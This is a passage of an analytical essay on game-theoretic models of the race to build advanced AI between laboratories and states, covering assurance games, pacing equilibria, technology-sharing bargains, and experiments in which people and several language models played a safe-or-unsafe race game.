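Katzke and Futerman illustrate their game with payoffs of 10 each for mutual restraint and 1 each for mutual racing. If a lone racer gets 2 and its rival 0, as their definition requires, a state should hold back once it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is above one in nine, or about 11 percent. The threshold in the example from Roussel and colleagues' model is much higher, at 48 percent. Neither set of payoffs was measured.

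The forum post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* compares building superintelligence with a ban under which nobody builds it. A state that builds alone is certain to win, but its system causes a disaster with probability p. If a disaster is n times as bad as winning is good, the game becomes an assurance game, in which each state prefers not to build if the others don't, once p exceeds 1/(n + 1). That threshold is 10 percent for n = 9 and 1 percent for n = 99. At a risk of 15 percent, a disaster would have to be more than about 5.7 times as bad as winning is good.

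The post answers two writers who consider such a ban unworkable. Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, argued in 2024 that a treaty would be unstable because the incentive to break it and reach superintelligence first is too strong. Hunter Ash argued in 2026 that nuclear deterrence is no guide, because a country can own nuclear weapons without firing them but cannot build a superintelligence without using it. In Ash's view, a state that did not build one would have nothing to retaliate with.

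In the post's model, the fear of losing makes a state need more confidence that its rival will hold back, but it never turns an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, because a state whose rival holds back cannot lose. If winning is worth 1, losing −1 and disaster −9, and the risk of disaster is 15 percent, a state should hold back when it is more than 63 percent sure that its rival will too. If losing is worth −3, it needs to be 77 percent sure. Ash's worry is therefore a good reason to demand strong inspection, but it doesn't show that an agreement is impossible.

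The American Enterprise Institute's objection to stopping alone applies in either game, as did the laboratories' fear of slowing alone, so it cannot show which game the states are playing. Washington's move from regulating AI to accelerating it, which China-US Focus interprets as a prisoner's dilemma, cannot show this either. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) calls mutual restraint the rational choice for each state. However, a state can choose only its own restraint, and *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) adds that restraint requires enough confidence that the other side is constrained too. Martin and Kelly's second part, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, accordingly argues that outsiders can verify and audit limits on frontier development.

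Policy may also change which game the states are playing. Young (2025), in *Who's Driving?*, warns that AGI development may become a prisoner's dilemma if nobody intervenes, and proposes a consortium to turn it into a coordination game. Members would register large training runs in advance and share their models with each other. A member caught breaking the rules would lose access within 72 hours. In the original two-laboratory example, shared access worth more than 2 to each member would raise the payoff for mutual safety from 6 to above 8, so a laboratory would no longer gain by cheating. Young admits that a laboratory could hide a small model and scale it up later, and that rival blocs might form instead of one consortium. A member that left would also keep everything it had already copied, which could make leaving more tempting as the shared models improved.

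### How decisive is the prize?

The case for racing depends on a large W. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that building AGI first would let a state dominate the others. If AI improves in many small steps, being one step ahead may not give a state a decisive advantage, and it might need to be fifteen steps ahead. Rivals can also narrow a lead by stealing models, learning from their outputs or sabotaging data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that AI that rapidly improves itself could open up a wide lead, but it would also make loss of control more likely, and if control were lost, no state would hold the advantage.

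They express the argument as changes to a payoff table. The table starts as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a lone racer gets 4 and its rival gets 0. The dangers of a race cut the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1, and doubts about a decisive advantage cut the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3.

Racing is then no longer strictly better against a restrained rival. A state gets 3 either way if its rival holds back, but if its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. It therefore still does better to race if it has any doubt that its rival will hold back. The argument needs some further gain from cooperation to break the tie. If mutual restraint were worth 3.5, a state would hold back once it thought its rival was more than two-thirds likely to do the same. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect cooperation to bring extra benefits,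 and they add that a state's own racing makes its rival more likely to race.

Their doubts are in tension with Katzke and Futerman's argument, although both oppose racing. If winning would be less decisive, states have less reason to race, but rivals also have less reason to attack, and such an attack is one of the dangers Katzke and Futerman rely on.

### An assumed risk of 15 percent

Roussel and colleagues base the 15 percent on surveys of AI researchers. Median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5 percent, and in an earlier survey, the combined estimate for bad or extremely bad outcomes was 31 percent. None of these figures measures how much more dangerous racing is than pausing.

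The number also does two jobs in the model, because 1 − s sets both the danger of racing and the speed it buys. The thresholds for level states, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, look quite different if the speed gained stays at 0.15 while the danger changes:

| Risk if a racer wins | Thresholds when speed changes with risk | Thresholds when speed stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9 and 5.2 | 6.8 and 32.1 |
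| 15% | 1.6 and 8.9 | 1.6 and 8.9 |
| 31% | 0.5 and 22.6 | 0.3 and 2.9 |

In each pair, the first number is the C at which a state pauses if its rival pauses, and the second is the C at which it pauses even if its rival races. If more dangerous racing is also faster, greater danger makes an agreement easier to keep but stopping alone harder. If the speed is fixed, greater danger makes both easier. A moratorium can be rational in all of these cases, but any particular threshold depends on a relationship between speed and danger that nobody has measured.

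### Whose fear counts?

States act on the cost they perceive, which Roussel and colleagues argue is rising. They cite expert warnings, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, and President Biden's executive order on AI safety of the same year. President Trump has since rescinded that order, as China-US Focus notes, so political concern can also fall. Much of this evidence concerns how likely people think a disaster is, whereas C is how much worse a disaster would be than losing to the rival. A government that regards defeat as the end of the nation may put C close to zero.

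A state also acts through people whose interests can differ from its own. Roussel and colleagues point out that American presidents face elections every four years, which can favour short-term choices over the country's long-term interest. Leaders may also have private reasons to race. One commenter on *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* suggests that a leader might hope superintelligence would save them from ageing and death. If Katzke and Futerman are right that superintelligence would concentrate power within a country, the people who control it could gain even if their country lost.

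As with the two laboratories, one sceptical state can prevent joint restraint. Suppose the head start is 0.1, W = 1 and σ = 0.1, and the leader puts C at 5 and the laggard at 2. The leader pauses whatever the laggard does, because its C is above its higher threshold of 4.3. The laggard races, because it would join a pause only if it put C at 2.8 or more. But if the leader could credibly promise that losing safely would be worth 0.3 to the laggard instead of nothing, the laggard's threshold would fall to about 1.7, and it would pause too.

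## How mutual restraint can last over time

In most of the games so far, each side chose once. Laboratories and governments in a real race choose repeatedly and can respond to what their rivals did last time. A laboratory tempted to go fast today then has to weigh the gain against how its rival will behave tomorrow. This can be enough to keep both sides careful without a regulator, even in a prisoner's dilemma.

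### Repeating the two-laboratory game

Suppose laboratories A and B play the original game every year, with no fixed end, and each values a payoff next year at δ times the same payoff now. The discount factor δ is close to 1 for a patient laboratory and close to 0 for an impatient one. Both follow a grim trigger, which means they work safely until one of them goes fast, then both go fast in every later year.

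A laboratory gets a payoff of 6 a year if it keeps to the rule. If it breaks the rule, it gets 8 once and 3 a year from then on. The discounted average of those payoffs is 8(1 − δ) + 3δ, where δ is the weight the laboratory gives next year's payoff relative to this year's. Breaking the rule is therefore no better than keeping it if δ is at least 0.4. So both laboratories can work safely indefinitely if each values next year's payoff at 40 percent or more of this year's.

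The punishment is credible because going fast is the best reply to a rival that goes fast, so each laboratory would carry it out in its own interest. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, credit James Friedman with showing that sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome that all of them prefer to an equilibrium of the single game. The folk theorem goes further and covers almost any outcome that gives each player more than the others could hold it down to. That set is very large, so the theorem doesn't predict which outcome will occur, and racing every year is still an equilibrium. Axelrod (2006), in *The evolution of cooperation*, describes computer tournaments in which the most robust strategy was more forgiving than a grim trigger. It started by cooperating and then copied the other player's last move.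 Axelrod's condition for such strategies to do well is a long enough "shadow of the future", which is the same requirement as a high δ.

Mutual restraint breaks down if both laboratories know which year will be the last. Neither can be punished later for going fast in that year, so both will go fast regardless of what happened before. That removes the reason for restraint in the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Restraint can last if the end is uncertain and unlikely enough in any given year. If the race has a chance h of ending each year, δ falls to δ(1 − h), so with δ = 0.9 restraint can last as long as h is below about 56 percent. However, going fast may also make a laboratory more likely to be the winner when the race ends. If that raised the payoff for going fast against a careful rival from 8 to 14, h would have to be below about 19 percent.

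Repeated games also leave out accumulated knowledge, which matters a lot in research. Each year of the two-laboratory game starts from the same position, but a real laboratory that cheats for a year keeps what it learned and may still be ahead long after its rival has responded.

### A race against a rising safety threshold

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study a race in which progress accumulates. They wrote the paper after Dario Amodei called in September 2026 for companies to "pace" frontier AI, and they ask when two profit-maximising firms would do so without government intervention.

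Each firm chooses a development speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Its capability is the sum of its past progress, so a firm that pauses keeps what it has and can restart at any time. A safety threshold rises at a constant rate g, between 0 and 1. The threshold represents the state of safety research, or how well institutions have prepared.

There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm is above it, a disaster can strike at any moment, and the hazard either stays constant or grows with the distance above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Even if firms pause, systems already above the threshold stay dangerous until safety catches up.

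A firm with capability A earns profits at the rate exp(αA − βA′) when its rival has capability A′. Its profits grow at rate α when it races and shrink at rate β when its rival races. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger than β, so both firms earn more when they advance together. They also assume that each firm discounts future profits at a rate r greater than α − β, which keeps total discounted profits finite.

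Suppose that the firms are level and exactly at the threshold. If both pace, they advance at speed g, face no danger, and see their profits grow at rate g(α − β). For each unit of initial profit, this is worth

1/(r − g(α − β)).

If both race, their profits grow at α − β, but a disaster may end them. With a constant hazard λ, racing is worth

1/(r − (α − β) + λ).

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β). The right-hand side is the growth each firm gives up when both slow from full speed to g.

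A firm that slows alone gives up more. It loses growth of (1 − g)α from its own slower progress, and it doesn't get any of this back, because its rival carries on at full speed. Slowing against a rival that always races is therefore worthwhile only if λ is above (1 − g)α, and only for a firm that is ahead, since the laggard's speed doesn't affect the danger. These two comparisons produce three cases:

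- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing by both firms is not.

If the hazard grows with distance from the threshold, the same cutoffs apply to the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold equally valuable. The equilibria here are Markov perfect. Each firm's strategy depends only on the current capabilities and safety threshold, not on how the firms got there, and is a best reply from every possible position.

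### A worked example

In this example, α = 2, β = 1, r = 3, g = 0.5 and the hazard is a constant 0.9. The unit of time is arbitrary and is set here to ten years. Racing adds 20 percent a year to a firm's own profits and takes 10 percent a year off its rival's. Firms discount the future at 30 percent a year, and the hazard above the threshold is 9 percent a year.

The cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, or 5 and 10 percent a year. Pacing is worth 0.400 and racing 0.345, or about 4 and 3.4 years of initial profits. Both firms would prefer to pace, but because 0.9 lies between the cutoffs, they could also get stuck racing, as in the assurance game.

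Faster progress in safety changes the result:

| Safety progress, g | Lower cutoff | Upper cutoff | Value if both pace | Value if both race | Equilibria at a hazard of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.9 | 0.339 | 0.345 | Racing |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.400 | 0.345 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.417 | 0.345 | Pacing |

At g = 0.05, a firm that paces makes almost no progress, so both firms prefer to race despite the hazard of 0.9. At g = 0.6, the upper cutoff falls to 0.8, so racing is no longer an equilibrium at that hazard.

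Below the lower cutoff, the game is a deadlock, so helping the firms to trust each other would achieve nothing.

### Why slowing alone fails

In Fudenberg and Koh's example of the middle case, the leader is at the threshold, a capability of 0.2, and the follower is at 0.1. The leader slows to the pace of safety research while the follower races to catch up, which takes a fifth of a unit of time, or two years.

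Whether the leader should slow down depends on what it expects the follower to do next. If the follower slows down too, slowing down is worth about 0.370 to the leader. If the follower keeps racing, the leader gets two safe years but loses its lead, and must then race again from an even position. That is worth 0.3396, slightly less than the 0.3448 from racing all along.

The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports a prediction by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that rivals will follow a convincing commitment to caution. That prediction therefore describes only one of the two equilibria here.

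A large lead also makes pacing less attractive. With the numbers above, a leader at the threshold that expects the follower to join it is willing to wait only if its capability lead is below about 0.29. At that lead, it earns about 2.4 times as much as the follower. With a bigger lead, it would have to give up too much before the follower caught up, so it races. Followers can help by catching up quickly, which is why a firm that is behind races even in the pacing equilibrium.

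Firms that are already above the threshold face a similar problem. If neither is ahead, both have to stop completely and wait, with no growth in profits and a continuing hazard of 9 percent a year. In the example, they do so only if safety research will catch up within about 15 months. Otherwise both keep racing, even though they would have paced if they had started at the threshold. Companies that would keep to a pause today may therefore reject one after another year or two of racing.

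Above the upper cutoff, a leader at the threshold gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival is certain to keep racing. When the firms are level, neither can reduce the danger alone, because the other still determines how far the most advanced system is above the threshold. But a firm that drops back makes its rival the leader, and the rival then has its own reason to slow down. It is therefore no longer an equilibrium for both firms to race in every position. Other patterns of behaviour may still be unsafe, and firms far enough above the threshold still race.

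### When is the threat to race again credible?

Firms can also base their choices on what happened earlier, as the two laboratories did with the grim trigger. Under this strategy, both firms pace until one breaks the agreement, and then both race forever. In the worked example, a firm that breaks the agreement gets 0.345 instead of 0.400, because its rival sees the breach at once and matches its speed before it can build a lead. This protection is weaker if firms can hide their progress for a time.

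The threat is credible when racing is the best reply to a racing rival. Fudenberg and Koh prove this for hazards that never exceed (1 − g)α. In that range, the grim trigger sustains permanent pacing exactly when both firms prefer pacing to racing at every stage. Above that level, a threat to race forever may not be credible, since a leader would rather slow down. But the firms then need a threat less, because pacing is an equilibrium without one.

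So moderate danger makes retaliation believable and great danger makes it less necessary. Only when the danger is low do both routes fail.

Fudenberg and Koh show that below the lower cutoff, no arrangement of rewards and punishments can sustain permanent pacing in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies that remain best replies after every possible history. This is because either firm can guarantee itself the value of racing. If r plus the effective hazard is also greater than (α² + β²)/(α − β), the only possible equilibrium outcome when the firms start level at the threshold is that both race forever.

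With α = 2 and β = 1, the second condition requires the hazard and the discount rate to sum to more than 5. A hazard of 0.3 and a discount rate of 5 would satisfy it, and no pattern of promises and threats could then slow either firm, even temporarily. With the example's discount rate of 3, the sum is only 3.3, so partial restraint may be possible.

For greater dangers, Fudenberg and Koh put a ceiling on the probability of disaster by any given date. A firm can guarantee itself a certain payoff by pausing. Its rival may pull ahead, but the rival also wants to survive, and its efforts to avoid a disaster protect the firm that paused. The rival can count on the same guarantee at a later date, which improves what the first firm can expect now, and repeating the argument raises the guarantee further. No equilibrium can be so dangerous that the firms would get less than this guarantee.

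The proof requires r > α and g > 0.5, and its ceiling on risk can be well above the actual risk. At a hazard of 0.9 in the worked example, pausing guarantees a firm less than racing does, whatever the value of g, so the ceiling is the risk from constant racing, which is 59 percent over ten years. The proof gives a lower ceiling only when the hazard is far higher.

An agreement that benefits both firms, and that they reliably keep, can still endanger other people. If r plus a constant hazard is less than α, and the hazard lies between the two cutoffs, both firms can earn more by taking turns, with one racing while the other waits, than by pacing. The worked example meets these conditions if the discount rate is 1.05 instead of 3. When the firms take turns, they repeatedly exceed the safety threshold.

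### Stopping for good

Fudenberg and Koh reached a more optimistic result in *Racing to Ruin*, their paper from two months earlier. In the paper's model, a firm that stops can never restart, and only further development creates danger, so the danger ends when both firms stop. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a certain point in every equilibrium.

That point comes when the hazard reaches the rate at which a firm's profits would grow if it advanced alone. A firm would stop there even if its rival stayed where it was. Each firm therefore knows that if it stops, the other will stop at once too, so neither has a reason to continue.

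Competition still takes both firms too far. With the profits from the worked example, they keep going until the hazard reaches α, or 20 percent a year. If they chose a common stopping point together, they would stop at α − β, or 10 percent a year.

A stop that nobody can reverse is more convincing than a slowdown, but a firm that makes one can no longer threaten to race again. *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, shows why this is risky. In one case it considers, two rational firms would both like to stop immediately, but each learns of the other's stop only after a delay and thinks the other might be irrationally committed to racing. If the firms have little trust in each other, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If trust is moderate, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria. If it is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

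### Keeping the laggard in the race

In both models, firms earn profits as they go and nobody ever wins outright. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a race that can be won. Two states do research that sometimes yields a discovery and sometimes causes an accident that harms both. One of the discoveries is a transformative form of AI that ends the race and benefits whoever makes it, but nobody knows in advance which one it is.

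Stafford and Trager look for a bargain in which the laggard stops its research and the leader shares an older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays constant. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard restarts its research, both go back to racing permanently. Under the bargain, the laggard gets technology without doing the research, the leader is sure to win, and both suffer fewer accidents.

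In one example, this works only when the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. A laggard only one discovery behind has too good a chance of winning to give up, while a leader three or more ahead has so little to fear from a race that it would not keep sharing. If each discovery brings smaller immediate benefits, the upper limit on the gap can disappear, because a laggard that is far enough behind then drops out anyway.

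Paying the laggard not to race would fail on its own, because the leader would pull ahead until the laggard was no longer a threat and then stop paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it would refuse the deal at the start. A promise to compensate the laggard for losing, like the one that brought the two states to a joint pause in the previous example, therefore works only if something makes the leader keep it. Sharing technology helps because it keeps the laggard close enough to punish the leader for breaking the promise.

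### Faster safety research and greater patience

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, faster safety research makes pacing more likely because careful firms can then move faster, so they give up less by holding back. But in the models by Gan and by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, it encourages racing by making racing safer. Which effect matters more probably depends on the kind of research. Research that slightly reduces the risk of deploying a poorly understood system also makes racing more attractive, while research that raises the level of capability at which everyone can be confident of safety benefits the firms that wait for it.

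How much faster safety research must be depends on how the hazard grows. In Fudenberg and Koh's version of the example, the hazard starts at zero and rises by about 6.4 for each unit of distance above the threshold. At g = 0.5, this gives the same effective hazard of 0.9. Raising g to 0.6 cuts the upper cutoff to 0.8, as before, but also lowers the effective hazard to about 0.77, because racing firms take longer to get far above the threshold. The racing equilibrium survives until g reaches about 0.66. If the hazard rose by less than 4 per unit, no rate of safety progress below the firms' own top speed would remove it. In this model, more safety research always favours pacing, but funding it may not be enough to end a race.

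Patience matters for a similar reason if the hazard grows as the race goes on. The greatest danger then comes later, and a patient firm gives it more weight. With a constant hazard, the cutoffs do not depend on the discount rate. In the version with a rising hazard and g = 0.5, cutting the discount rate from 3 to 2 (30 to 20 percent a year) raises the effective hazard from 0.9 to about 1.12. That is above the upper cutoff of 1, so it is no longer an equilibrium for both firms to race.

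A government cannot order a company to be patient, but it can affect how much the company expects to gain from surviving. A company that fears running out of money next year will care little about a hazard that peaks in ten years. Secure long-term funding might help, although the turn-taking result shows that patient companies can also cooperate on something more dangerous than pacing.

### Who else is in the race, and who pays?

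Fudenberg and Koh's pacing results are for two firms. The danger depends on the most advanced firm, so a third firm that ignored the others could put all of them at risk by itself. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that the results might apply to the United States and China, but a government's payoffs are harder to describe as a stream of profits than a firm's.

In the model, safety also advances at a fixed rate g, whatever the firms do. In practice, the firms employ many safety researchers and could raise g by moving other staff to safety work. Slower development might also lower g if researchers need more capable systems to study. The firms in the model also know exactly where the threshold is. If two real firms disagreed about it, each could believe it was pacing while one accused the other of racing.

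The most important omission is the harm a disaster would do to everyone outside the firms. In the model, a disaster costs each firm only its future profits. In the worked example with a hazard of 0.3, racing is worth 0.435 and pacing 0.400, so both firms race, with a 26 percent chance of disaster within ten years. Both firms prefer this outcome, so it is not a coordination failure.

Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if firms took wider losses into account. Pacing would become as good as racing at that hazard if a disaster also cost each firm about 2.7 years of profits at the rate it was then earning. A liability rule could impose some of that cost.

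## How people and language models play a race game

In most of the models so far, racers work out their best replies. Two experiments from 2026 tested what people and AI systems do in a small race. Both use a game based on the one in *To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020).

In each round, every company chooses safe or unsafe development. In the version used for the experiments, a safe choice moves the company one step forward and an unsafe choice moves it 1.5 steps. The companies divide a benefit of 4 in proportion to how far each moved that round, and a safe company then loses 1 for its precautions. With two companies, each round is the deadlock described earlier. They get 1 each if both are safe and 2 each if both are unsafe. If only one is unsafe, it gets 2.4 and the safe company gets 0.6.

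The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth and every later round it has a 20 percent chance of ending, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The company furthest ahead at the end wins a prize of 100, which tied companies share. A winner may then suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. The chance of a setback is a fixed maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner was unsafe. If the maximum is 60 percent, a winner that was unsafe in half the rounds has a 30 percent chance of one. A loser keeps its earnings from the rounds, no matter how often it was unsafe.

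Han and colleagues analysed the race with evolutionary game theory, which doesn't require players to calculate. Each member of a population follows a simple strategy, such as always being unsafe, and occasionally compares its payoff with another member's. In the version fitted to the human experiment, the probability that a player with payoff f copies one with payoff f′ is 1/(1 + e^(−β(f′ − f))). At β = 2, a player has a 98 percent chance of copying someone who earns 2 more. At β = 0.01, the chance is only 62 percent even when the other player earns 50 more. Players also occasionally switch strategies at random, so a strategy that has died out can return.

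In *To Regulate or Not*, the effect of risk-taking on society depends on the length of the race. If a company can achieve supremacy soon, companies that ignore safety win, which harms society. In a longer race, society would gain from more risk-taking under some conditions, and a safety rule would then do harm.

### What the payoffs predict

Suppose first that each of two companies is either always safe or always unsafe throughout the race. If both are safe, they tie and each gets 59 (50 from the prize and 9 from the rounds). If only one is safe, it loses the race and gets 5.4 (9 × 0.6), while the unsafe company wins the prize and gets 121.6 (100 + 9 × 2.4), which it keeps only if it avoids a setback. If both are unsafe, each gets 68, again only if it avoids a setback.

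Let p be the maximum risk, which an always-unsafe winner faces in full. Safe is the best reply to safe if 59 ≥ 121.6(1 − p), which means p must be at least about 0.515. Unsafe is the best reply to unsafe if 68(1 − p) ≥ 5.4, which means p must be at most about 0.921. Below 0.515, the only equilibrium is both players being unsafe, and above 0.921, it is both being safe. Between these values, both outcomes are equilibria, as in the assurance game.

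| Maximum risk | Both safe | Safe alone | Unsafe alone | Both unsafe | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 5.4 | 109.4 | 61.2 | Both unsafe |
| 60% | 59 | 5.4 | 48.6 | 27.2 | Both safe, or both unsafe |
| 90% | 59 | 5.4 | 12.2 | 6.8 | Both safe, or both unsafe |

The last two rows have the same equilibria but require very different amounts of trust. At 60 percent, a company should be safe only if it thinks its rival is at least 68 percent likely to be safe, while at 90 percent that threshold falls to 3 percent.

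Real players can also respond to each other. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* adds two strategies that copy the rival's last move, one starting safe and the other unsafe. Always being safe is then never an equilibrium, because a company that is unsafe once and safe afterwards beats an always-safe rival by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, that company's chance of a setback is only 10 percent. At maximum risks of 10 and 60 percent, both companies start unsafe in every equilibrium. At 90 percent, the only equilibrium is for both to start safe and copy each other, so neither is ever unsafe.

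### How people played

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han ran the experiment. They recruited 471 people through the online platform Prolific, and 340 finished. Each played one race against another participant, in which both acted as companies seeking "technological supremacy". The prize of 100 was worth £2. After every round, participants saw both players' choices, progress and accumulated risk.

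Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered the predictions that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60, and that their appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, would predict how they played. Neither prediction held. From the second round onwards, participants played unsafely 55.8 percent of the time at 60 percent risk and 56.4 percent at 90. The difference is negligible, at 0.03 standard deviations, even though the amount of trust needed to justify safe play differs greatly between the two risk levels.

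After seeing this, they added a group with a maximum risk of 10 percent, who were unsafe 64.0 percent of the time. In simple t-tests, this group was unsafe more often than the other two, by about a third of a standard deviation (p = 0.027 and 0.016 after correction for multiple comparisons). But 69 percent of the added group were South African, compared with 23 and 43 percent of the other two. Neither difference is statistically significant in regressions that account for nationality, age, sex and the influence of paired players on each other. So it's hard to say whether the size of the danger affected people.

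The rival's behaviour seems to have mattered more. The odds that a participant would be unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just been unsafe, enough to raise a 50 percent chance to 70 percent. This estimate comes from an exploratory analysis and may partly reflect that some pairs were more reckless than others throughout. In the preregistered regression, which allows for such differences, an unsafe move by the rival multiplied the odds by only about 1.3 for a participant who had just been safe, and the result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057).

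The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen the safe option, the odds of a participant making an unsafe choice rose by about a third for each step they trailed (p = 0.048). Without an adjustment for the participant's first move, the p-value rises to 0.113. The estimated effect is reversed among participants who had just made an unsafe choice, with those ahead more likely to make another. This may be partly because people who prefer the unsafe option get ahead by choosing it. The experiment is therefore compatible with the theory that players who are behind take more risks, but it adds little support for it.

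People's play changed far less between 60 and 90 percent risk than evolutionary theory predicts. When imitation closely follows payoffs, the theory predicts a switch from almost entirely unsafe play to almost entirely safe play. Fernández Domingos and Han get a better fit by setting β to 0.01, so that payoffs barely guide imitation, and letting players switch strategies at random 5 percent of the time. This fit is only weak support for the theory, because exactly half of all choices would be unsafe if all four strategies were equally common, so any model with enough noise will come fairly close to what people did.

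Participants' tendency to follow the rival's last move resembles the copying strategy that did well in Axelrod's tournaments. Copying helps two players who start safe to stay safe, but it also spreads unsafe play once either of them is unsafe. Participants who were unsafe in the first round tended to be unsafe later, but this association is only marginally significant in regressions that include the rival's last move.

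### How language models played

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, put seven language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, into the same race. Each played 30 two-company races against a copy of itself. Most of the seven were small or fast versions of their developers' models, so the word "frontier" in the paper's subtitle doesn't fit most of them well. The table gives the share of unsafe choices at each risk level for the five models with published figures, alongside the evolutionary prediction for strong imitation.

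| | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary prediction | 99.2% | 98.0% | 1.9% |
| People, from round 2 | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 100.0% | 80.1% | 69.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 100.0% | 72.3% | 53.9% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% |

The other two models were Claude Sonnet 5, which made unsafe choices 22 percent of the time over the first five rounds, and Claude Opus 5, which made them 33 percent of the time. Opus 5 was unsafe in nearly every decision when the risk was 10 percent and in almost none when it was 90 percent. Its overall rate implies that it was also almost always safe when the risk was 60 percent.

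Those choices match an equilibrium of the two-strategy game at every risk level, and where there are two equilibria, they match the better one. They also always give the pair the highest joint payoff, including at 10 percent risk, where two unsafe companies earn slightly more than two safe ones. Races between copies of one model therefore can't show whether it was responding to its rival's incentives or choosing what was best for both. Races between Opus 5 and one of the Gemini models would be more informative.

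GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe about as often as people were, but its choices followed a different pattern. Pham and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each group, predicting unsafe choices from five facts about the race. The rival's last move carried 48 percent of the predictive weight for people and only 7 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. The most important fact was the gap between the companies for GPT-5-nano, and the level of risk for two of the Gemini models. Only Claude Sonnet 5 had a profile like the human one, with 51 percent of the weight on the rival's last move.

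People's play was also much more varied. Pham and colleagues grouped similar sequences of play into eleven patterns. All eleven occurred among the human players, while every race by Claude Opus 5 fell into two of them. Some of this difference comes from comparing 340 different people with repeated runs of one model. One person playing 30 races might look repetitive too.

Instructions strongly affected how the models played. Pham and colleagues told some models how much risk their company's executive was willing to take, using a six-level scale. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50.5 percentage points for GPT-5-nano and 98.2 for GPT-5.4-nano. GPT-5.4-nano's unsafe play changed by only about 8 points across the game's three risk levels. If companies or governments used such systems to advise on a real race, the advice could depend more on who wrote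 the instructions than on how dangerous the race was.

It isn't clear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small older model outside the main seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97.4 percent of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22.2 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 16.7 percent of the time. When they presented the same game in eight different stories, Qwen was never unsafe in the story about technology but was unsafe up to about a third of the time in others. They report no such test for the seven main models, which may well do better.

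### More than two companies

In the version with three to five companies, the total benefit per round is still 4. With N companies, each gets 4/N per round if all are unsafe and 4/N − 1 if all are safe. If five companies are all safe, each therefore loses 0.2 per round, and its only reward is a fifth of the prize.

The two-strategy calculation also applies here. If all N companies always play safe, each gets 100/N + 9(4/N − 1). If one switches to unsafe, it gets (100 + 54/(N + 0.5)) multiplied by its chance of avoiding a setback. Universal safety is therefore stable only when the maximum risk is above a threshold, which rises with the number of companies from about 51 percent for two to 83 percent for five. With three or more companies, universal unsafe play is an equilibrium at every level of risk, because a company that alone plays safe earns nothing or makes a loss.

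| Companies | Lowest maximum risk at which all-safe is stable | GPT-5-nano, unsafe choices | GPT-5.4-nano, unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 69% | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| Four | 78% | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| Five | 83% | 21.9% | 84.0% |

Pham and colleagues ran these larger races only with the two OpenAI models in the table. Neither model became steadily less safe as the number of companies grew. GPT-5-nano was unsafe more often when strictly last than when leading or tied for the lead (33.1 versus 19.7 percent), while GPT-5.4-nano's rates barely differed. Each figure in the table is based on 30 races, and the payoffs changed along with the number of companies, so these results are weak evidence of how the number of companies alone affects safety.

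### From a £2 prize to firms and states

The human experiment tested whether people respond to a given set of incentives as theory predicts, and they mostly did not. It cannot show that competition made them reckless, because everyone had a rival. Testing that would require a comparison group that developed the technology alone or had a smaller prize for coming first.

The danger in this game also differs from the one that worries people about frontier AI, because only a winner can suffer a setback and one company's carelessness never hurts another. Players couldn't talk, sign an agreement or punish each other outside the game. A laboratory's board has months to deliberate and far more than £2 at stake, which might make it more sensitive to risk than a Prolific participant, or more afraid of losing.

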